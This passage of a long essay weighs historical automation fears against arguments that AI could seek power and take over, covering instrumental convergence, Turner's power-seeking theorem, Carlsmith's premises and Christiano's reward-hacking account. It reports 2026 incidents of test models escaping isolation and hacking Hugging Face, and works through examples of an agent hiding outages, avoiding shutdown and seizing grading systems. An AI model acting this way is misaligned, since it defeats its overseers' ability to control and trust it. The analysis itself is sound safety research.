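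In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits grew at the expense of wages and rents. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise in step with output. Others blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

The main challenge to Allen's figures is *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Nicholas Crafts, who helped produce the estimates behind Allen's 46 per cent, says the correct figure is 39 per cent. The 12 per cent for wages is also disputed. Allen's own price index gives 18 per cent, and two other recent estimates give 35 and 46.5 per cent, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

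Crafts's larger objection is to how Allen measured labour's share of national income. The calculation should compare wages with the prices of what employers sell, not the prices of what workers buy. British manufactures were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so a weaver's wage could barely improve his life even as his employer had to sell more and more cloth to pay it. Allen, who lacked the data to make the right comparison, found that labour's share fell from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860. Crafts finds that it rose slightly, to 60 per cent. The share going to profits still grew, but mostly because the share going to landowners shrank.

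Crafts also points out that Britain's population was growing three times as fast as before. Judging by earlier experience, this growth alone should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. But they rose by 12 per cent, which he considers quite a good result.

Even on Crafts's figures, workers' purchasing power lagged behind output for much of the early nineteenth century, and a stockinger who was 25 when the Luddites met at Nottingham was 54 by 1840. Averages also understate the losses of the worst-hit workers, such as handloom weavers. They did well at first, when spinning machines made yarn cheap, but then the power loom arrived. A Lancashire weaver who could have earned six shillings a day in 1792 earned less than that in a week by 1826, working sixteen hours a day. Acemoglu and Johnson, following Thompson, add that mechanisation also did harm that wage indexes don't measure, by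 moving work into unhealthy factories where employers watched workers closely and gave them little say over how they worked.

### From Keynes to Frey and Osborne

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the fear a new name, *technological unemployment*. He warned that it arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary and predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off and might work fifteen hours a week.

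Unemployment rose sharply over the next two years, but mainly because the Depression had destroyed demand. In Britain it was usually below 3 per cent for two decades after the Second World War. Keynes was right about income, which has risen more than fourfold per head in both Britain and the United States, but badly wrong about leisure, since full-time employees still work well over thirty hours a week. People spent much of their new wealth on more things, and some of the best-paid now work the longest hours.

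The next great alarm came in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. *The Triple Revolution* predicted that cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and that millions of people would be unable to buy those goods because most income came from jobs. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

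US unemployment was then about 5 per cent. In February 1966 a national commission that Congress had set up to study automation concluded, in effect, that the group had misread the problem. The commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, blamed persistent unemployment mainly on weak demand and wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent by 1969, and the economy went on to add tens of millions of jobs. The fall in unemployment fits the commission's diagnosis, because a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War were raising demand at the time. The commission also recommended public jobs for the unemployed and a minimum income for families, which people who cite it to dismiss fears of automation tend to omit.

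In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were in occupations with more than a 70 per cent chance of being automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Their estimate started the last wave of alarm about automation before language models. To produce it, they asked machine-learning experts to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job demands, and applied it to 702 occupations.

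Frey and Osborne had estimated only what machines would be technically able to do, not how many employers would buy them, but newspapers often reported their estimate as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 OECD paper that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, for example, but Arntz and colleagues found in a survey of individual workers that about three-quarters of those clerks worked in groups or dealt with people face to face. When they assessed the tasks individual workers did, they found that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

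The lower figure is not necessarily the better estimate, because an employer can redesign a job so that the awkward tasks disappear or pass to somebody else, as factory owners did with weaving. Anyone who took 47 per cent as a prediction of mass unemployment within ten years was wrong, though. In early 2023 the US unemployment rate was 3.4 per cent, the lowest in more than half a century. Frey and Osborne's second decade runs until 2033, and software is now far more capable than any they could examine.

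### What people were afraid of

Nearly all of these fears were about wages, status and bargaining power. Stockingers wanted better piece rates, croppers wanted employers to keep needing their skill, and farm labourers needed winter work. "The Triple Revolution" (1964) raised concerns about how people without jobs would live. In all these cases the machines' owners stayed in charge, which was often what people objected to.

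Few of the people who worried about machines expected them to rule. Butler did, at least on paper, but he wrote half a century after the Luddites, and machines did not threaten his job. Wiener came closer to fearing both machine rule and job loss. He warned that a few people might govern through machines, and in the same book he wrongly predicted that automatic factories would cause worse unemployment than the Depression.

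The old fears most resemble gradual disempowerment when they concern bargaining power. Breaking frames could win concessions because employers still needed knitters. Ricardo considered a case in which an employer no longer needs some of his workers. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could produce more by feeding horses the food that now goes to fifty of them, so he replaces those fifty with horses. Unless his income grows enough for him to employ the men as well, they have to find other work or go hungry. The men lose their bargaining power even though the horses do not seek control and still belong to the farmer.

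## What the history of technology shows about machine control

Sceptics argue that the present fear of AI is probably overstated, because over the past two centuries people have repeatedly feared what machines would do to them and those fears turned out to be overstated.

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth traced worry about machines replacing workers back to the Industrial Revolution. They concluded that predictions of widespread, lasting unemployment had mostly been wrong. The labour economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that people notice the work machines take over and overlook the work that machines make more valuable. American banks, for example, installed about 400,000 cash machines, yet employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than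 in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and had the tellers sell loans and credit cards.

### What the record leaves out

Fears about machines were overstated on average, but some were justified. Handloom weavers, for example, were right to fear the power loom. Mokyr and colleagues accept this and warn against making light of what displaced workers lost. Some other fears came true later than expected. Banks have cut many teller jobs since 2010 because customers now use their phones for what they used to do at the counter.

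A bigger problem is that the historical record is nearly all about jobs. A knitting frame could put a stockinger out of work without resisting human control, and an AI agent running a power grid could lock out its engineers while the company still paid them all. The record is therefore relevant to gradual disempowerment, but barely to takeover.

Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?* (2026), cite the printing press as a precedent for fears about controlling AI. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but within decades printers were producing Martin Luther's pamphlets, and church reform fed political revolt. Rulers later used the press themselves, as James I did when he commissioned an English Bible. Ravetz and colleagues say that printing seemed for a while to have gone feral, like goats that destroy an island's vegetation, before the state tamed it. They add that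 such taming is not guaranteed. Taming the press took most of a century, even though people were behind every loss of control because a press could not set its own type. An AI agent can write and run programs.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* offers a longer list of precedents, including railways, aviation, nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and recommends that AI also be subject to government standards and competent regulators. These are better comparisons than the knitting frame because regulators had to work out how to control each of them. But the fear about AI is that it might try to evade inspection, which a faulty aircraft does not do.

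Only civilisations that survive their technologies can compile a record of past alarms. Suppose a hundred civilisations each invent ten technologies, and each technology has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the civilisation that invents it. About 35 civilisations would survive all ten. The other 65 would have no historians, and historians in the 35 survivors would find ten alarms and no disasters, just as if the technologies had been harmless.

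This objection weakens the sceptic's argument less than it seems to. People would survive mass unemployment and record it, so the record of false alarms about jobs stands. People could also survive a takeover and remember it. And survivors can count narrow escapes, which should be common where the danger is high. There have been several with nuclear weapons, including one in September 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. There have been none with power looms or electric motors, which is decent evidence that they never threatened humanity's survival, but little evidence about other kinds of machines.

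### Why work did not run out

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. *Displacement* happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. *Reinstatement* happens when new tasks appear at which people have the advantage, as when cars created work for mechanics and driving instructors.

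Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 60. Machines then take over 20 of those 60, and people's share falls to 40 per cent. If 50 new tasks appear, the economy grows by half, whether people or machines do them. If people do all the new tasks, they do 90 out of 150, and their share returns to 60 per cent. If machines do them, people still do 40 tasks, but their share falls to about 27 per cent.

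The model does not guarantee that people get the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that displacement ran about twice as fast as reinstatement over the next thirty years. On this account, people have continued to find work because they were the cheapest or only way to do most new tasks. A machine that could pick up a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person would remove that reason, regardless of what happened with earlier machines.

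Jobs can also survive for reasons outside the model. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that radiology was instead expected to grow for decades, though apparently no one had identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. He wondered whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks. For example, someone has to be accountable when a tumour is missed.

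### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that new tasks would always make up for the work that machines took over. In 1983 he compared workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then disappeared after tractors arrived.

Horses also seemed safe from replacement by machines for decades. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways spread during this period, but they brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. By 1960 the number had fallen to about 3 million, even though someone in 1900 could have cited sixty years of evidence that new machines always end up making more work for horses.

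Tractors replaced horses because horses had little to offer except muscle. Farmers' children could learn new trades, so they moved to the cities and found other work. That ability protects people less against machines that also learn. Always being *relatively* better at something would not guarantee people a living either. A horse in 1950 could still pull a cart, but the work no longer paid for its oats.

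Some economists expect people to keep paying for human company and attention. Alex Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to goods whose value depends on the person who provides them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that tastes change, and that television and film already outsell theatre by at least twenty to one.

A better reply to Leontief's comparison is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. They might live well on income from land and shares, or from taxes on the owners of machines, even if nobody needed their labour. The comparison is therefore weak as a forecast of poverty. It works better as a warning about bargaining power, because people who had lost the power to strike would depend on keeping their property and votes.

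### AI as normal technology

Narayanan's talk drew on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay he wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute with Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, where Narayanan teaches. It is the strongest current form of the argument from history, partly because it accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

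Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method from building products with it, and both from *diffusion*, the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Their main example is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and then they had to hire and train people differently. AI seems to be following the same course. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in September 2025, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used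 one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings, and they would keep people in control by limiting that power. Nuclear plants already work this way, with narrow automatic systems for the parts that are too fast for people and operators in charge of the whole. People who worry about losing control usually expect more capable systems to gain more power. Most of them doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which means getting the system to pursue what people want.

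Engineers can audit a system before use, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what its task requires, and fit circuit breakers that stop it when a reading goes out of range. An AI agent on the electricity grid, for example, could propose schedules through an account that cannot change passwords, while a separate, much simpler program rejected any order that would black out the control room. These controls don't require the agent to share the engineers' goals. In the *guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's working lives.

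### What the critics say

Some of the criticism is about the word "normal". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that AI might transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work. Mounk replied that a change on the scale of electricity still sounded pretty abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about a future in which AI does most of what workers do now. Narayanan and Kapoor can concede this point about the word without giving up any important part of their argument.

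*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the reasoning instead. It argues that slow adoption tells us much more about the institutions that adopt a technology than about the technology itself, and that a change can take decades and still be unlike any before it. It also objects that anyone who relied only on the record of false alarms could never expect a change larger than those already in the record.

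Some also question whether AI can outdo people at all. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The critic replies that this is true only because they credit every improvement in AI to the people using it. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which he claimed beat the strongest computers playing alone. By about 2013, the human no longer improved the team's play. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history but think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. The critic responds that people also struggled to predict protein structures, and not because they were too slow.

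The objection most relevant to takeover is that limits on an AI system's power work only if somebody imposes them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that companies in a race have reasons to put up with errors, and that armed forces already use AI. The law professor Paul Ohm, who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, makes a related complaint in a 2026 review for the online journal Jotwell. He thinks they say too little about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, which is a worry about companies ruling through machines.

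### How the thesis fared in 2026

The economic half has held up well. Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth in the United States was average, unemployment was under 5 per cent, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still increasing. Driverless taxis also fit the pattern. Skorburg (2026) writes in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo spent more than a decade developing its cars before it opened its driverless service to the public, starting on sunny, gridded streets near Phoenix. By June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of today's AI agents protects people from a takeover for now, but Waymo's record shows that engineers can overcome this kind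 of unreliability.

Other claims have held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor cited the software around social media recommendations, up to a million lines of code, as an example of work that programmers still had to do by hand. A year later, *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports, Anthropic's programming agent had written about 90 per cent of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The same essay cites estimates that language models trail the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent and could match them by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but it would come close to refuting it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test because winning a debate doesn't count, and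 they doubt that getting people to give to charity does either.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, models running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for building AI software. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

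The admission about testing weakens their argument the most. In 2025 they had written that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it, which made slow diffusion look like a safeguard. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been deployed to customers. An agent can escape from a laboratory even when businesses are slow to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI system could slip out of control. The *guide* itself says that readers can accept the argument about the economy without accepting the one about safety.

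Narayanan and Kapoor now call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that needs research, better tools and changes inside companies. They still maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that extra money for control will probably do more good than extra money for alignment. They also think the incidents support their view that problems will become visible early, since the agents were bad at hiding their traces, did little serious harm and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is a fair description of the summer of 2026, but it would be less reassuring if agents became good at hiding their traces before companies knew how to supervise them.

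Thompson thinks the thesis is most vulnerable to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. The *guide* answers that a better design cannot remove limits outside the system, such as laws and access to equipment, but concedes in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. In *At a glance*, they list an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

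### Choosing what to compare AI with

Much of this dispute is about the *reference class*, the statistical term for a group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old cyclist will die this year gets one answer from data on 50-year-olds and another from data on cyclists. Christiano says that no reference class exists for an AI takeover. Sceptics say the reference class is plainly general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy over decades.

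Sceptics compare AI with earlier major technologies. Economic historians count roughly two dozen of these, from farming and writing to the computer, and none has taken control of its makers. That record does not imply a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event by adding one to the number of times it has occurred and dividing by the number of cases plus two. For no takeovers in 24 cases, it gives 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent. This figure is unreliable because it treats writing and AI as equally likely to take control, but the record alone cannot support a much more confident answer. Comparing AI with the arrival of humans among the other apes would give a far higher probability. That comparison is also flawed, because the other apes did not build humans, test them or decide what to connect them to, as people do with AI.

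Ohm thinks the burden of proof falls on people who say that the coming decades will be unlike any others. That is a sensible rule for a debate, but it works poorly for insurance, which homeowners buy without proof that their house will burn down. But if a large enough disaster justified any precaution, no matter how unlikely the disaster was, people could never stop taking precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not start from a probability. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2 per cent of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, one that may turn out to be zero once people know more. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares the risk to that of nuclear war instead, because it depends on billions of choices that nobody has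 made yet. Both are partly right, since research can narrow down whether training tends to produce systems that seek power, but companies and the governments that regulate them decide whether such a system gets the access it would need.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) is by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental doom. They expect new risks to look much like old ones. But they recommend examining the actual pathways by which a catastrophe could happen, and for an AI takeover that means asking why a machine would seek power.

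## The argument that machines would seek power

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer, expected machines to take control but did not explain why they would want to. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he argued that once machines could learn from experience, they would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

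Turing also described how a schoolmaster might train such a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The pleasure key would tend to preserve the machine's current character and the pain key would disrupt it, so the machine would gradually settle into behaviour that the schoolmaster liked. Developers who train AI systems by reward do something similar today. Turing did not discuss what a clever machine might do if it could press the keys itself.

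### Wiener's broom and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener came closer to giving a reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal Science. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere once it has started, they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. He imagined generals training a machine on war games. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the expense of everything else, including the country's survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it.

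Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what somebody has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel had not changed his mind when he wrote about Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981).

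Samuel was an odd person to make this argument, because he had written one of the first programs that learned, which played draughts. It scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces ahead. It adjusted the weights whenever looking several moves further ahead gave a different score. In 1959 Samuel reported that eight or ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to beat its programmer. He had supplied the features and the rule for changing the weights, but he could not have supplied the weights themselves, because he did not know what good ones were.

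Everything in the program came from Samuel, but he could not have predicted its moves. Turing had already written in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. The developers of a language model know much less, because nobody chooses even the features.

Samuel's reply is still a good answer to the idea that a machine might suddenly develop a will of its own. It also implies that whoever chose the training method is responsible for the result. But the broom in Wiener's example had no will of its own and caused a flood by following its instructions.

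### Why almost any goal would do

The modern argument starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that a sufficiently capable robot built only to win at chess would resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more resources, unless its designers took special care to prevent this. The robot would do so because it couldn't win games while switched off and more computing power would help it win more of them.

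The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same *instrumental* goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. He called this *instrumental convergence*. His list included staying in operation, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, acquiring resources and keeping the same final goals. If engineers were about to reprogram a chess robot to prefer draughts, for example, the robot could predict that it would win less chess afterwards, so it would have a reason to stop them.

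Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips. Some sceptics take the reasoning behind the example seriously, though the example itself is often ridiculed. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) dismisses the conscious, malevolent machine of *The Terminator* as science fiction. It treats the problem of intermediate goals separately, as a case of people who mean no harm causing a disaster by accident.

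Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Wiener's broom as an example in a talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. The broom gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. After a few buckets, it is 99 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. One more bucket would make it 99.9 per cent sure, and nobody thought to subtract points for flooding the workshop, so it fetches another. If the broom has an off switch, switching it off early makes a full cauldron less likely, so it scores better if nobody can reach the switch. Giving it extra points for being switched off doesn't solve the problem, because it would then have a reason to frighten somebody into pressing the switch.

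The argument requires the broom to plan ahead, understand that people might stop it, and pursue a high score by any means, but not to fear death or enjoy power. Real systems may not meet those three requirements, and a few vivid examples can't show how often such behaviour would occur.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and several colleagues tried to replace the examples with a proof in their 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

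An agent has two actions. One shuts it down, which is outcome A. The other takes it to a junction, where it can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always picks the best outcome has a 3/4 chance of avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 outcomes beyond the junction, the chance would be 99/100.

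Counting gives the same result without random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does better by going to the junction. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for problems with many steps. If one choice leads to all the options that another offers, or to a matching set, plus others, then for most ways of shuffling the rewards the best plan is to keep the larger set of options open.

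They also gave a definition of power. The power of a position is how well an agent could do from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over all the goals it might have. If the values in the small case lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the agent can expect 0.5 from shutdown, where it has to take what it gets. From the junction it can expect 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this is also 3/4.)

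There are two main difficulties with using this theorem to predict a takeover. The first is that an AI system's goals are not random. Companies train their systems to do what customers want, including stopping when told to, but the theorem gives a goal that training has made very unlikely as much weight as one it has made likely. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised this problem in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). The second is that, even if goals were random, Gallow found that a rational agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but he found no similar bias towards acquiring resources or the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that instrumental reasoning supports Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

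The other difficulty is that keeping options open is far from conquest, a point the philosopher David Thorstad made in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). In the small case, suppose B is sitting idle, C is doing ordinary work and D is seizing the electricity grid. The agent then avoids shutdown three times out of four, but it seizes the grid only one time in four, as often as it shuts itself down.

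A defender of the theorem would say that I should have treated seizing the grid as a way to reach further outcomes, since an agent that controls the grid can still sit idle, carry on working or do many other things. That is fair, but an attempt to seize the grid can fail. Suppose the agent expects 60 points from ordinary work, 100 from controlling the grid and nothing if the engineers catch it trying. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. An agent's motive for a takeover therefore depends partly on how likely it is to succeed.

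In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind tried to address the first difficulty by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent had received in training. They argued that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they had to assume that training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit, which is close to what Gallow disputes. Turner has since written that he fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper, though he stands by a later and more general version. I think the theorem is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a strange or malicious goal could make a machine avoid being switched off, but it is close to useless for estimating how likely a takeover is.

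### Six premises multiplied together

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the whole argument as a list of premises. He gave each one a probability of being true by 2070, assuming that the premises before it are true. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concerns systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. He summarised it in a lecture at Harvard, *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* (Carlsmith, 2022).

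| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
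| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth line is roughly what Christiano means by takeover. The sixth adds a judgement about how bad that would be, and someone who thought machines might run the world well could reject it while accepting the other five.

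Carlsmith's total was about 5 per cent when he finished the report in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the premises can move the total that far. If the third and fifth premises each rise from 40 to 60 per cent, the total becomes 11.6 per cent. Anyone who thinks that companies already have such systems, or will soon, can set the first two premises to 100 per cent and get just under 10 per cent without changing the others.

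Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached very different overall estimates. Thorstad's was about 0.00002 per cent, and Nate Soares's was more than 77 per cent. Readers can use the list of premises to find the one on which the reviewers disagree.

### Is the chain too long?

Many people distrust any argument that needs six things to be true. Ten steps that are each 80 per cent likely have an 11 per cent chance of all happening, and Tversky and Kahneman's work with forecasters showed that people underestimate how much added detail lowers a story's probability. Critics raised this objection again in October 2026. It works well against a specific scenario that includes dates, hacked power stations and named companies, since each of those details could easily be wrong.

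The objection that many steps are unlikely to all happen works less well against Carlsmith's list, because the steps are not independent. Suppose nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and each is equally likely. Three things have to go wrong, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so if alignment is easy and a 90 per cent chance if it is hard. Each then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5 per cent. The correct probability that all three go wrong is 36.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which alignment is hard.

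Safety measures can be linked in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that present safeguards "could in fact all fail for the same essential reason". If so, using several of them together would add little protection.

Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for the error of splitting an event into many stages and giving each one too low a probability. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump had about a 2 per cent chance. But a candidate who had cleared the first four would be stronger than anyone had thought, and ought to have had much better than even odds at the fifth. One famous failed forecast doesn't discredit the method, and Carlsmith tried to allow for this problem.

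A catastrophe may also come about in several ways. A calculation that covers only released products would miss an agent that broke out during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Sceptics can reply that many things could also avert a catastrophe, such as a failed test, a suspicious accountant, a treaty, or a machine that puts little effort into its goals. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to settle the question. The argument rests mostly on its third premise, which depends on what training does to a system.

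### Training for high scores

Christiano's version of the argument starts there. It makes no claim about most possible goals, so Gallow's point about random draws doesn't apply to it. Christiano presented an early form in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), which he introduced as "a little bit on the crazier end". He no longer adds that caveat. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that in theory this could always have led agents to seek power and resources, undermine human control and cover their tracks, in pursuit of goals that are only correlated with reward. He thinks that recent incidents have made the danger more than theoretical.

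The first step is reward hacking. *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish report by Spider's Web on Christiano's lectures, compares it to getting hold of the answers to a test. Christiano argues that models sometimes respond to being punished for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the grid agent earns 70 points for honest work, 100 for hiding outages successfully and nothing if the engineers find out. If they catch half of its attempts, hiding outages earns 50 points on average, less than honest work does. If the agent happens to find a method that they catch only one time in ten, hiding earns 90 on average. Training then strengthens that method, because the score is the same whether an outage never happened or nobody noticed it.

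People can lower the agent's score by interfering with it. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano expects such systems to look for ways to reduce that risk. They would do better if people were distracted or relied on compromised tools. If a task is too hard to do honestly, an agent may do best by taking over whatever awards the score. It then has to stop anyone from taking back control. An agent that captured the grading system might need to control the company's other computers to keep it, and Christiano thinks this could escalate, through other companies and human allies, until people were no longer in charge.

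Taking over would be a much bigger step than faking a test result. Christiano himself says that the agents in the July attack did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's fears, lists several points at which the process could stop. The agent might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, it might decide that the risks weren't worth it, or people might notice while they could still put things right.

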